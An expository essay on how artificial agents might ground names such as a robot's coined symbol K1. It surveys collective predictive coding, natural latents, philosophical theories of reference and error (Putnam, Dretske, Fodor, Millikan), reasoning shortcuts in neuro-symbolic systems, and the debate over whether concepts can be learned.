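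Two agents played the game with images of handwritten digits and of fruit, which they saw from different viewpoints. They formed categories and shared names about as well as a central program that could use both agents' data. Talking also improved the agents' internal representations, though nobody had labelled the images or rewarded the agents.

### Collective predictive coding

From this work, Taniguchi's group developed the hypothesis of *collective predictive coding*. In predictive coding, an agent predicts what it will sense and uses its errors to correct its internal model. According to the hypothesis, a community does something similar through language. *Atom as an Agent* (2026) gives the example of people looking at one apple from different sides. Each person uses the word "apple" to predict what they will see, and the word links the separate views into a common description.

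The earlier models assumed that a community has a shared variable without explaining why. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) derives the variable from both agents looking at the same object. Suppose half the objects in a workshop are metal. The tapping robot gets a positive reading from 90% of metal objects and 10% of the others, and so does the conductivity robot. If they examined separate, randomly chosen objects, both would get positive readings 25% of the time. When they examine the same object, both get positive readings 41% of the time, which is 1.64 times as often. Their private readings are therefore related before the robots communicate.

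If the world consists of distinct kinds of object, an object's kind can explain some of this relationship, and a name can stand for the kind. The model of collective predictive coding assumes that the kind explains all of it. This is the mediation condition again, with the two robots' readings as the two parts of the data. The assumption is only approximate. For example, large metal pans might ring longer and conduct better than small ones, so the readings could still be related among metal objects.

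Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa tested the account with two simulated agents and 256 objects of four kinds. Each agent received a different, noisy view of the objects and started with its own categories. Over 16 repetitions, agents that played the naming game recovered the four kinds better on average than agents in the comparison conditions, and their joint model fitted the simulated world better. Agents that played the game also did better in a second experiment with images. But the researchers had built the four kinds into the simulated world, so the simulation is evidence that agents can find shared categories when distinct kinds exist.

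They also acknowledge that the derivation does not single out one way of dividing the world into kinds, and they call the shared variable only a "candidate" for what a symbol refers to. The agents still have to align their private names through conversation. Joint attention in the model means only that both agents observe the same object. The model does not explain how people come to know that they are attending to something together.

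Other researchers have extended the naming game to emotions in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) and *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (2026). Emotion words suit the social version well because people may partly create emotion categories by sharing them. It is much less plausible that robots could change whether the lead weight is metal by agreeing on a name.

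### Agreement on an artefact

Agents can agree perfectly and still be wrong about what they have found. Suppose Alice and Bob have hammers from the same factory, and the heads come loose in cold weather. A loose head adds a high, slow-fading note whatever the hammer hits. The robots tap many wooden blocks, some on cold days and some on warm ones, and their readings form two clusters. Within each cluster, pitch and decay time vary independently, and either reading alone is enough to tell whether the head was loose. The cluster label is therefore a natural latent. Alice and Bob can translate each other's names without loss, even though no property of a block makes it a K1.

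Wentworth and Lorell could reply that their theorem concerns translation and was never meant to show that a name refers to a property of the objects. The variable also stands for something real, the state of the hammers, and the robots are mistaken only in thinking that they can learn about the blocks from it. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but then someone who wants K1 to refer to a property needs more than the theorem.

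A defender of the social version might bring in agents with different sensors, but agreement on names alone would not show whether each agent had evidence for them. A loose hammer does not affect electrical contacts, so the conductivity robot's readings would show no trace of the pattern. If those readings fit K1 and K2 equally well, the acceptance probability is always 1, and the conductivity robot adopts whatever the tapping robot proposes. The two robots would then agree about every block, although only the tapping robot had any evidence. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa sensibly measure agreement on names separately from how well each agent's categories match the world.

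Redundancy between agents is a better test than agreement on names. A name is redundant if each robot could work it out from its own readings, without being told. The loose hammer fails this test because the robot that measures conductivity would have to guess the name. If robots with very different sensors can all work out a name, it is unlikely to reflect a fault in any one sensor.

Agents with different sensors can still be misled in the same way if they share the same surroundings. On the workbench that was half steel plate, a robot with a microphone and a robot that feels vibrations would agree about which blocks ring, but the plate would mislead them both. Wentworth and Lorell mention that separately trained neural networks tend to develop similar internal representations, but many of those networks learn from photographs and text that people produced, so the similarity may also come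 from what their training data has in common. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the broader hypothesis that a wide variety of minds should converge on the same concepts.

### How often natural latents exist

An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the data always agree about something and are otherwise independent. Few real measurements meet this condition. In the tidy workshop, a single metal object with a dull ring would violate it.

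The problem is worse at small scales. A commenter on *Natural Latents*, an online introduction to the idea, pointed out that you can't tell from any single atom in a dog that it belongs to a dog, since the same atom in the same state could be part of a cat. So even for an ordinary category like "dog", redundancy fails completely at the scale of atoms.

Wentworth and Lorell respond by using larger parts and accepting approximation. One roll of a loaded die gives little information about how it is loaded, but 500 rolls give a good estimate, and another 500 give nearly the same one. Similarly, *Natural Latents* suggests comparing large random groups of dogs. Each group reveals the general characteristics of dogs, and once someone knows those, one group gives little further information about another.

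The same approach helps the hammer robot. One pitch reading that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about a yes-or-no property. If errors are independent between taps, nine taps leave about 0.01 bits at most. Two sets of nine taps would therefore come very close to meeting the redundancy condition.

But the larger parts may share a different latent variable from the one we intended. A lead weight sounds dull at every tap, so the errors are not independent, and a thousand taps will not show that it is metal. The sets of taps all share the variable of whether the object rings. To find a variable closer to whether the object is metal, the robot would need parts that include other kinds of evidence, such as conductivity. The conditions test whether a variable is natural for a given division of the data into parts, but someone still has to choose that division.

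Requiring agents to make the same predictions is also a problem because real agents rarely agree exactly, and a small difference in their predictions can greatly change their natural latents. Suppose two agents predict the output of a cable that carries messages of a million random bits. One is certain that the output will copy the input. The other is almost certain that the output will be noise, but gives a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to a perfect copy. By a standard measure, their predictions differ by at most 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the million-bit message. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the entire message, and the second agent's is almost nothing.

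Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this gap. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, they point to another version of the theory without this problem, based on short programs that reproduce the data. They also hoped to prove that a strict natural latent exists whenever an approximate one of a looser, partly random kind does. They withdrew the proof after finding a fatal flaw, so it remains unclear how widely the strict conditions can apply.

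### Whether a whole community can be wrong

Suppose every robot in a factory has a hammer, and they all call the glass bowl K1. If the name refers to whatever the robots currently share, they cannot be mistaken about the bowl. The view of names as procedures had the same problem with a single robot, and adding more robots of the same type doesn't solve it.

A defender can answer that the name refers to what agents *could* share, including agents that have not yet joined. When a conductivity robot joins the factory, it may be unable to detect the hammer robots' category. The community would then have reason to revise how it uses K1, much as people stopped calling whales fish.

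The answer depends on which newcomers count. If every possible agent counts, few names will refer to anything, since some agents cannot detect even large differences between objects. The word "red" depends heavily on human eyes, and someone blind from birth cannot apply it by looking, but we do not usually conclude that "red" refers to nothing. If only agents with suitable sensors count, we need a way to decide which sensors are suitable for K1. Contacts that measure conductivity seem relevant if the name is supposed to stand for metal but not if it is supposed to stand for ringing, so the choice of agents already depends on what the name refers to.

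## Which property a name picks out, and what counts as an error

Suppose the engineer puts a pottery bowl with a hard glaze under the hammer. It rings at 2.0 kHz for 0.9 seconds, and the robot calls it K1, although it contains no metal. This is an easy case for the robot because the reading is 0.14 from the K1 centre, no further than object C's reading, and 1.57 from the other centre.

| What K1 is true of | Is the bowl a K1? |
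|---|---|
| Whatever gives a reading in the cluster | Yes |
| Whatever passes the hammer test | Yes |
| Whatever has the hidden property, if that is being metal | No |
| Whatever has the hidden property, if that is low internal friction | Yes |
| Whatever robots with hammers can all detect | Yes |
| Whatever robots with hammers and robots with electrical contacts can all detect | No |

People who hold that K1 means the hammer test can still recognise some mistakes. If a spanner falls beside the microphone while the robot is tapping a wooden block, the robot may record the spanner's ring, and they can say that it failed to carry out the test. There was no such failure with the bowl.

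If K1 refers to a hidden property, there is more room for error, but the robot's use of K1 is wrong only if that property is being metal. Vibrations die away slowly in materials with low internal friction, such as steel, glass and a hard glaze, and quickly in lead. So if K1 names whatever explains the ringing, low internal friction is a better candidate than being metal. The robot would then be right to apply K1 to the bowl and not to the lead weight.

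### The qua problem

Objects A, B and C are metal, but they are also hard, solid and small enough to fit under the hammer. The robot might have named object A as a piece of metal, as a hard thing or as a solid object. It is hard to say which of these properties a name picks out, and philosophers call this difficulty the *qua problem*, from the Latin word for "as".

The robot left D, E and F out of the group, and they are solid too, so K1 presumably doesn't mean "solid object". More objects would rule out more candidate meanings, but no list of examples can rule out all but one. If the workshop contains 20 more objects, there are 2²⁰ (just over a million) ways to sort them into K1s and others, all consistent with the first six. Most of these groupings match no property that anyone would care about, but the six examples don't show which properties matter.

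People usually settle which property a name picks out by using a word they already have. Putnam's account of "water" assumes that the sample is a *liquid*, which stops the name from attaching to its coldness or transparency. Kripke's speakers use *substance* the same way, but the robot has no such words.

Oved's model of mental baptism needs a way to determine which property a name picks out without relying on such words. Her learner picks out a hidden property by the features it explains, so different features can lead to different properties. In a basket of McIntosh apples, being fruit may explain why the apples contain seeds, while being McIntoshes may explain their particular flavour, and a learner could name both properties.

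On this account, what K1 refers to depends on which similarities the robot was trying to explain. It coined the name to explain similarities in pitch and decay time, which suggests that K1 refers to low internal friction and that the bowl is a K1. If it had coined the name to explain why some objects both ring and conduct electricity, being metal would be a better candidate for what K1 refers to, and calling the bowl a K1 would be a mistake. This account suits a robot because the robot doesn't need to have the idea of metal first.

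It leaves one choice open, because a property that explains something can have its own explanation. Low internal friction explains the long ring, and the way the atoms are bonded explains the low internal friction. The bowl and a steel pan both have low internal friction, but their atoms are bonded differently. So "the hidden property that explains the ringing" could be true or false of the bowl, depending on whether the name refers to low internal friction or to the way the pan's atoms are bonded.

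### The disjunction problem

The robot's later use of the name raises another difficulty. It applies K1 to steel pans and to glazed bowls. An engineer who thinks K1 means "metal" will count the bowls as mistakes. But K1 could instead mean "metal or glazed bowl", in which case the robot has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the logical term for an "or" statement.

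The problem arises for any theory on which a name stands for whatever causes an agent to use it, because mistakes have causes too. In a standard example, someone sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If "horse" stands for whatever causes that thought, it means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the thought was true.

A theory of error has to do more than rule out contrived meanings such as "metal or glazed bowl". The robot would also be right about the bowl if the name meant "thing that rings", which is as ordinary a meaning as "metal".

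### Dretske's learning period

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a symbol gets its meaning while the agent is learning to use it. A teacher shows the learner good examples in good conditions and corrects it until it uses the symbol only for the right things. The meaning is then settled, and if something else later triggers the symbol, the learner has made an error.

If the robot's learning period was the first six taps, this gives the engineer's answer. Only metal objects were called K1 in that period, so calling the bowl K1 is a mistake. But the robot may not have stopped learning. If it recalculates its centres after each tap, adding the bowl moves the K1 centre from (2.1, 1.0) to about (2.08, 0.98). The bowl is then another training example, and there is no obvious reason for learning to have ended at six objects rather than seven.

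Jerry Fodor raised a deeper objection. If the bowl had been on the bench during the learning period, the robot would have called it K1 then too. So the robot had never learned to detect only metal, and it was just luck that no bowl was there. Dretske could answer that a teacher would have corrected the robot. That works for a child learning the word "horse" from its parents, but nobody taught the robot K1. When there is a teacher, the learner's symbol seems to get its meaning from what the teacher had in mind, which Taddeo and Floridi ruled out.

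The learning period also does not help with the qua problem. Every object that the robot called K1 in those six taps was metal, but every one also had low internal friction.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares the different causes of a symbol's use. Hilary Putnam explained and criticised it in *A Theory of Reference*, a chapter based on his Gifford Lectures. Cats cause people to use the word "cat", and so do pictures of cats, plastic cats and meows. Fodor thought that the other connections depend on the one with cats. If cats did not cause people to say "cat", pictures of cats would not do so either. But if the pictures stopped having this effect, cats would still have it. According to Fodor, "cat" refers to cats because the dependence runs only one way.

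We apply Fodor's test to the robot by asking whether bowls cause it to use K1 only because metal things do. Suppose the engineer resets the detector to accept only pitches above 3 kHz. The steel pans no longer cause the robot to use K1, and neither do the bowls. She could instead add a check that rejects anything that does not conduct electricity, which would exclude the bowls and keep the pans, or just as easily one that rejects anything that does conduct, which would do the reverse. So neither connection depends on the other, but both depend on the fact that ringing causes the robot to use K1. On Fodor's test, K1 therefore refers to things that ring, including the bowl.

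The result would be different for a robot that corrected itself. Suppose it had contacts as well as a hammer, and stopped using K1 for any object that turned out not to be like the others in most respects. Bowls would then cause it to use K1 only until it learned more about them, while metal things would continue to cause it to use K1. Fodor's theory suits agents like this much better than it suits a fixed detector.

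Putnam doubted that the dependence runs only one way even for people. If pictures of cats did not make people say "cat", the most likely reason might be that most people had no idea what cats look like, so cats would not make them say it either. He thought Fodor could answer this by claiming only that cats *sometimes* have this effect, since some biologists would presumably still recognise one. He therefore granted the theory for "cat" and turned to other words.

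One of Putnam's counterexamples to Fodor's causal theory of reference was an invented word, "superbillionaire", for anyone worth at least 100 billion dollars. Suppose there are half a dozen such people, they hide the extent of their wealth, and they and everyone close to them avoid the word. Superbillionaires might then never cause anyone to say "superbillionaire", yet the word would still refer to them. Fodor could exempt words that have definitions, but Putnam replied that we have to interpret a language before we know which of its words have them. Fodor wanted a theory that explained reference without relying on interpretation.

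The word "witch" poses another problem because there are no witches to cause anyone to say it. Fodor could say that witches would cause people to use the word if there were any. Putnam thought this claim might not make sense, because he doubted that the idea of magical powers was coherent.

Neither example matters much for K1, which has no definition and which the robot applies to real objects, but Putnam's example of soldiers matters more. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier", as real soldiers do. For Fodor's theory to work, it must be possible for the pretenders to stop having this effect while the real soldiers keep it. Putnam argued that as long as "soldier" means soldier, we should expect people who claim to be soldiers to have this effect. If they stopped having it, the word would most likely have changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would not cause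 people to use it either. Fodor could imagine people who never mistake a pretender for a soldier, but they would be very unlike us. The glazed bowl is like the pretender, and a robot with only a hammer cannot tell it from the real thing.

Putnam also questioned the idea of a cause. If a man ignores his doctor's advice about diet and exercise and has a heart attack, we may say that his habits caused it or that his high blood pressure did, depending on what we want to know. Similarly, an engineer checking the microphone will say that the sound caused the robot to use K1, and one sorting scrap will say that the bowl did. If what counts as the cause depends on someone's interests, a causal theory of reference still relies partly on an outside interpreter.

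### Millikan and what the detector is for

A diseased heart that pumps badly is still supposed to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood for our ancestors. The philosopher Ruth Millikan thought this kind of function could explain error. On her view, a detector makes a mistake when it fails to do what detectors of its kind were selected to do, whatever it actually responds to.

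If the robot has been sorting objects into bins for a year, its detector may have a function in this sense. Suppose a scrap dealer buys the contents of the left-hand bin but pays only for metal, and the engineers have kept this detector and discarded others because it made money. The detector's function is then to find metal, and the bowl is an error even though the robot followed its procedure perfectly. If the buyer had instead been a wind chime maker who wanted the objects for their sound, the same detector's function would be to find things that ring, and the bowl would be a success.

 

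A brand-new robot is a problem for this account because its K1 has no history of success and therefore no function, so the robot cannot misapply it. Even a history of success can leave open which property a detector is for. Biologists can describe the detector a frog uses to catch flies as being for flies, for food or for small dark moving things, because in the frog's pond these were nearly always the same. If every ringing object that reached the scrap dealer was metal, it may seem equally arbitrary to say that the robot's detector is for metal. A defender can fairly reply that the dealer paid because the objects were metal and would not have paid for the ringing alone, so metal rather than ringing explains the detector's success.

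Millikan also discussed which properties are worth naming, and Giunchiglia and Bagchi (2021) use her theory in *Classifying concepts via visual properties* to organise visual categories for computers. As they explain it, concepts serve to recognise *substances*, which are things we can learn about in one encounter and recognise in the next, where what we learned still holds and not by accident. Gold, fish and individual things such as the Colosseum are all substances in this sense. Something inside a substance causes the outward features by which we recognise it.

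A preference for categories whose members have more in common favours metal over ringing. Someone who learns that one metal object conducts heat and electricity can expect the same of the next, while a steel pan and a glazed bowl share little beyond their sound. But the preference favours steel even more, since pieces of steel resemble each other more closely than metals do in general. Giunchiglia and Bagchi acknowledge the same difficulty with fish, since a person can recognise the same chinook salmon as a salmon or as a fish, depending on the purpose. To give each category in their system a single name, they match visual properties to verbal definitions, with a person's help if necessary.

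### A robot that asks its teacher

A robot with a teacher can avoid some of these difficulties by asking questions. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Mininger and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns words while it moves foam blocks around a table. The paper first appeared in *Advances in Cognitive Systems* in 2012, and the 2025 date is that of a reposted copy.

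The robot starts out knowing that colour, size and shape are properties, but it knows no words for particular colours, sizes or shapes. Its vision system keeps a separate feature space for each property. The one for colour, for example, contains the average red, green and blue values of each block. When the teacher uses a new word, the robot proceeds as follows:

1. It asks which of the three properties the word describes.
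2. If the teacher answers that "orange" is a colour, it creates an arbitrary internal symbol, such as C31, in the colour space and links the word to it.
3. When the teacher points out a block and says "This is orange", it stores the block's colour values as an example of C31 and ignores the block's size and shape.
4. It labels later blocks by comparing them with the stored examples nearest to them.

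Because the word and the symbol are separate, "orange" could have a second symbol in the shape space, for the fruit. The teacher could also tell the robot that "red" is a shape, and the robot would learn it as one.

For each property, Mohan and colleagues tested the robot on 12 objects, drawn from a set with four colours, two sizes and four shapes. They asked questions such as "What color is this?" and supplied the right word whenever the robot was wrong or didn't know. They repeated this until the robot's performance settled and averaged the results over three runs.

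| Property | Objects named correctly | Average examples needed per word |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 1 |
| Size | 100% | 1.5 |
| Shape | 96% | 12.9 |

These figures measure how fast the robot learns a word once it knows which property the word describes. They don't measure how much the question helped, because there was no comparison with a robot that had to work out the property for itself. The question should help, though, because a single large orange triangle is an equally good example of "large", "orange" and "triangle". Without the question, the robot would need at least one more block to work out which property the word describes.

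The robot cannot ask such a question about prepositions, so the problem reappears. When the teacher first shows it a square that is "left of" a circle, the two may also be level with each other, and the robot treats this as part of the meaning. It drops the requirement only after seeing squares further forward or back. It also needs several examples to learn whether distance matters. On average, it needed 3.17 examples per preposition to get about 94% of 144 test arrangements right, and 4.67 for "near".

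Asking works because the designers had already divided the world into three properties. Mohan and colleagues point out that the robot cannot learn words that fit none of them. It could not learn "metal", for example. They also assumed that the teacher would rarely make a mistake. Still, the hammer robot could use the same method if it had a general idea of a material. It could ask whether K1 was a word for a material or for a sound. If the answer was "material", applying K1 to the bowl would be an error, even though the robot could not yet detect it. "Material" would then have the same role for K1 as "liquid" has for "water".

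### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Researchers can measure a version of these problems in trained *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which a neural network turns an image into symbols and a fixed set of rules works out an answer from them. Designers usually train the whole system on the final answers alone, without telling the network which symbols are correct.

The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a case in which a neuro-symbolic system gives accurate answers that obey its rules but connects its symbols to the wrong things. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and Teso, 2023) had earlier described shortcuts as unintended best solutions to the training problem. Training does not push the network away from a shortcut, because no other solution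 scores higher.

The simplest example is a system that takes two handwritten binary digits and reports whether they differ. If its network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the system still gets every answer right.

| Digits shown | Digits as the network reads them | Do they differ? | Correct sum | Sum the network would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
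| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | 2 | 0 |

More training images of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every case. But if the designers ask for the sum of the digits instead, the swapped network gets two of the four cases wrong, and training will correct it.

The number of shortcuts depends on how the network reads the image. If it reads both digits together, it can map each of the four pairs to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. To answer correctly, it must map matching pairs to matching pairs and differing pairs to differing pairs. It can do each in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so 4 × 4 = 16 mappings give correct answers. One of these identifies every pair correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the network reads each digit separately, the only shortcut is to read each digit as the other.

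The number of shortcuts grows quickly. Marconato and colleagues describe a simplified driving task in which a car may go only if it sees a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. One of the eight combinations of these features allows the car to go, and the other seven require it to stop. By the same counting method, 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings give the right decision every time, and all but one of them are shortcuts.

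One of these shortcuts closely resembles the disjunction problem. The network's symbol for "red light" may respond to both red lights and pedestrians, and since the car has to stop for both, training never penalises the confusion. The fault shows up when the rules change, for example in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. If its driving system mistakes pedestrians for red lights, it will drive on when there are people in the road.

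### Finding and removing shortcuts

Designers can estimate the number of shortcuts before training. Countrss, a tool that Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024, turns the conditions on a valid mapping into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. It assumes that the network reads each feature separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. In 2026, Takemura and colleagues proposed a complementary method that checks whether the rules and examples leave only the intended mapping. According to Marconato and colleagues, if there are no shortcuts of this kind, many common systems that fit the training data perfectly must also have the right symbols. This assumes that each image determines which features are present and that those features determine the answer.

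Designers can compare several networks trained separately on the same task. If the networks give the right answers but interpret the images differently, at least some of them have learned shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have avoided shortcuts, because they may all have learned the same one.

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. For a network that reads binary digits separately, one image labelled "0" is enough to rule out the swap. A network that reads several features together may need labels for every combination, which soon becomes impractical. Another method needs fewer labels. It gives the network a few labelled examples of each concept and trains it to classify new images by their distance from the average of those examples, much as the hammer robot compares a reading with the centre of a group. This works only if the concepts form separate clusters.

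Another remedy is to make the system rebuild the original image from its symbols. This prevents it from using one symbol for two digits, because the symbol wouldn't determine which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent a swap, since a network that labels every 0 as "1" can learn to draw a 0 from that symbol. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reports a similar result for a system trained on a three-bit version of the digit task, which learned the wrong symbols even when it also had to reconstruct its input.

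Designers can also train one network on several tasks at once, but they need to choose the tasks carefully. Suppose a network learns to add digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Training it to give the product as well, as Marconato and colleagues suggest, would rule out this reading. But a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would still get the sums and products right, contrary to their claim that only the correct reading fits both examples. Also training the network to say whether the first digit is larger than the second would rule out the swap. Adding examples can work too. With 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 included, only the correct reading fits the sums, even without the other tasks.

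Remedies that work on small problems have done less well on realistic ones. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on the driving task, including labels for the concepts and comparison with labelled examples, and none prevented every shortcut.

All these counts assume the intended meaning of each symbol, and it is not obvious that every shortcut is an error by the network. Of the 15 shortcuts in the digit task, 12 give different pairs the same reading, so the network loses information it would need for other tasks. The other three keep all four pairs apart but label them unexpectedly. Someone who thinks a learned cluster is enough to ground a name could say that the network with the swapped digits has grounded both symbols, and that its "1" means zero. The designers will disagree, because they wrote the rules and meant "1" to stand for one. But if nobody had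 given the symbols familiar names, as nobody did with K1, it would be hard to say what the network had got wrong.

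## Whether a newly named concept is new or built from older ones

When the robot coins K1, it may become able to represent something new, or it may only gain a shorter way of expressing what it could already express. On Oved's model of mental baptism, a learner acquires a new atomic concept by testing hypotheses. Jerry Fodor argued for more than thirty years that no one can learn an atomic concept that way.

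### Fodor's argument

Fodor's usual illustration is an experiment with a made-up word. A woman sorts cards according to whether they are "flurg", and the experimenter tells her after each card whether she is right. She first guesses that the flurg cards are the ones with circles, and eventually settles on the green ones. Psychologists call this concept learning, but she has learned only what "flurg" means, because she could not have considered the hypothesis that flurg cards are green unless she could already think about green.

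Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, reconstruct the argument in numbered premises. Slightly rearranged, it runs as follows:

1. Every concept is either learned or innate (leaving aside blows to the head and futuristic surgery).
2. Learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about what it applies to.
3. A learner can express a hypothesis only in concepts it already has.
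4. So a learner can learn a new concept only by building it from older ones, which is impossible if the concept is atomic.
5. Nearly all concepts expressed by single words are atomic.
6. So nearly all of them are innate.

Fodor did not mean that babies think about carburettors. An innate concept might lie unused until some experience triggers it.

His evidence for the fifth premise was that definitions keep failing. Suppose "to paint" means to cover something with paint. An exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but doesn't paint them. Adding that a person must do it intentionally doesn't help, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint, yet he was painting a picture on the ceiling rather than painting the ceiling. Definitions in terms of sensor readings look even less promising. Carey (2011) holds in *Precis of the origin of concepts* that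 perceptual features cannot express what most words mean.

In 1981, Fodor doubted the conclusion, writing "I am not convinced myself". In 2008, he dropped the fifth premise and argued for a stronger conclusion, that nobody can learn any concept, atomic or complex. He reasoned that someone who tests the hypothesis that certain things are the ones that are green or triangular must think of things as green or triangular, and so already has that concept, even though it has parts.

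Fodor now thought people could acquire concepts without learning them, so this version does not make concepts innate. A learner would first form a stereotype from examples, which Fodor accepted as learning. The brain would then turn the stereotype into a concept that "locks" onto a property, through a biological process that does not involve weighing evidence.

Laurence and Margolis had already objected to an earlier form of this idea, arguing that an unknown biological process does not explain why people acquire the concepts they do. In the robot's case, an engineer can identify the process by reading the program. If the robot coins a name whenever its readings make a hidden property probable enough, it is responding to evidence, and it would be odd to class this with causes such as a blow to the head.

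The 2008 argument is least convincing for complex concepts. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) describe a dancer who has missed the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight movements. She watches the others and corrects her idea of the sequence until only one movement is missing. By the time she notices that movement, she is sure of the rest, and she then puts the whole sequence together in her mind for the first time. She has all her evidence before she has the concept, so she does not need the concept to weigh the evidence.

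A less confident dancer would form the whole sequence first and then watch again to check it. Margolis and Laurence think there is a good case that she has learned the concept before she checks it. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) offers a different answer for learners that generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner might hit on the right hypothesis by luck without being able to produce it at will, and would gain that ability by storing the hypothesis.

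But the dancer builds her concept from movements she already knows, so her case doesn't show how anyone could learn an atomic one.

### What the robot gains with K1

Suppose K1 abbreviates "high pitch and long decay". The robot can then replace K1 with the longer phrase in every rule without changing any rule's meaning. The name saves space, as "dozen" does, but it adds nothing to what the robot can express in principle.

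Suppose instead that K1 names whatever hidden property explains the readings, and that this property is low internal friction. The robot could already form the phrase "the hidden property that explains this ringing", but K1 is not just shorthand for that phrase, because the two can refer to different properties. If someone had hidden a buzzer in each pan and the buzzers had made all the noise, the phrase would have referred to the property of containing a buzzer. The pans would still have been K1s, because they would still have had low internal friction.

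The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf used a simpler example, which Rule and Piantadosi (2025) discuss in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*. Someone who can think of sandwiches only as "the thing I had for lunch" will lose track of them when she has pizza the next day. If she names them today, she can keep thinking about them whatever she eats later.

Oved relies on this difference. In her model, the description only links the name to the property, and the learner can state its hypothesis without using K1. So Oved can accept Fodor's third premise and reject the fourth step, because a learner can use old concepts to pick out a property without building the new concept from them.

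Fodor could try a longer phrase, "the property that actually explains these readings". It refers to low internal friction even when we imagine pans with buzzers, because "actually" ties it to what happened on the bench. A robot that could form this phrase could already express whatever K1 lets it express about the property. This is a good objection, but it depends on what the robot can already express, and the hammer robot has no symbol for "actually". A robot that had one would also need to keep a record of which readings it meant, while a robot with the name could delete the record.

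He could also divide the process into two steps and say that neither is learning a concept. First the robot infers, using only old concepts, that a hidden property exists. Then it attaches a label, which requires no further evidence. By this point the disagreement is mostly about the word "learning". The robot has an atomic name that it lacked before, and it coined the name because of how the objects sounded. If they had sounded different, it would have coined different names or none.

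Oved's learner still has to start with the ideas of a property and an explanation, but this is a much shorter list of innate concepts than Fodor's, which he estimated would cover at least the roughly half a million words in the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

### Learning to track a kind

Laurence and Margolis also think that people can learn atomic concepts, but they start from a different question. They ask what has to be true of someone who has a concept, and then how a person could get into that state. Any theory of what concepts refer to could answer the first question, and they chose Fodor's own theory of asymmetric dependence.

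On that theory, a person has the concept of a dog if something in her mind has the right causal connection to dogs. Laurence and Margolis call whatever maintains the connection a *sustaining mechanism*. For animals and other natural kinds, they suggest a mechanism with two parts. One is a store of typical signs, such as a dog's shape, movements and bark. The other is a tendency to count something as a dog only if it has the same underlying nature as typical dogs. A child who sees her first dog creates a new mental symbol, stores what she notices about the dog, and stops applying the symbol to things that turn out to be toys.

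The experiments they cite support both parts, but not equally well. Three-year-olds who heard a new word for an object applied it to objects of the same shape 95% of the time, but also to objects of other shapes 60% of the time, so shape was far from decisive. In another study, four- and five-year-olds tended to say that a dog would be more likely to stop being a dog if it lost its insides than if it lost its fur. Their average scores ranged from 65% to 93% across question types.

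A robot with only a hammer has the first part of the mechanism, and its use of K1 tracks ringing. The robot that also had electrical contacts and corrected itself has both parts, so its use of K1 may track metal, although nobody gave it a symbol for metal. On this theory, another robot that tracked metal with different sensors and different stored information would have the same concept. The stored signs keep K1 connected to metal but are not parts of the concept, so the concept can be atomic.

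Laurence and Margolis admit that this reply inherits the weaknesses of Fodor's theory of reference. They also set aside cases in which two kinds share every outward sign, and Rule and Piantadosi regard the reply as a promising sketch, not a finished account. It is still effective against Fodor, who could not easily reject his own theory of reference.

### Rule and Piantadosi's three distinctions

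Rule and Piantadosi think many participants in the debate have misdescribed what learners gain. They first distinguish what a mind can express in principle from what it can express with limited memory and time.

A system is *Turing-universal* if it can carry out every possible computation. Some very simple systems are universal, such as Rule 110, which consists of rows of black and white squares and eight rules for changing them. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are also universal, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If so, Fodor was right that learning a new concept cannot increase what a mind can express in principle, but we should not have expected it to, because a universal system can already express anything computable.

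Naming can still help a mind with limited memory. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at a time. It cannot directly express a concept that takes six, but it can name two groups of three and then combine the two names. So even a K1 that merely abbreviates could help a robot with limited memory form a rule that was previously too long. Fodor accepted this practical benefit in 1975 but thought it irrelevant to his argument, which concerned minds with unlimited resources.

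The claim about universality assumes that concepts are computations. But on Putnam's view, reference depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, so two robots that perform the same computations may refer to different properties. If he is right, a robot that can perform every computation may still be unable to think about some properties.

The second distinction is between concepts made of simpler concepts and concepts made of simpler computations. A letter in a computer's memory contains no smaller letters, but the computer stores it as a string of bits. Similarly, the concept of a dachshund might break down into simpler computations even if it doesn't break down into simpler concepts. A learner could then build hypotheses from parts that are not concepts, and test them. For example, if the robot's detector were a neural network, training would adjust hundreds of weights, and no single weight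 would have to represent anything by itself.

Fodor could accept that the token "K1" consists of bits, since the bits distinguish it from "K2" without describing K1s. The distinction counts against him only if the smaller parts help determine what the concept represents, as a detector's weights might. Rule and Piantadosi also concede that the distinction does not answer his 2008 argument, which applies to concepts with parts as well.

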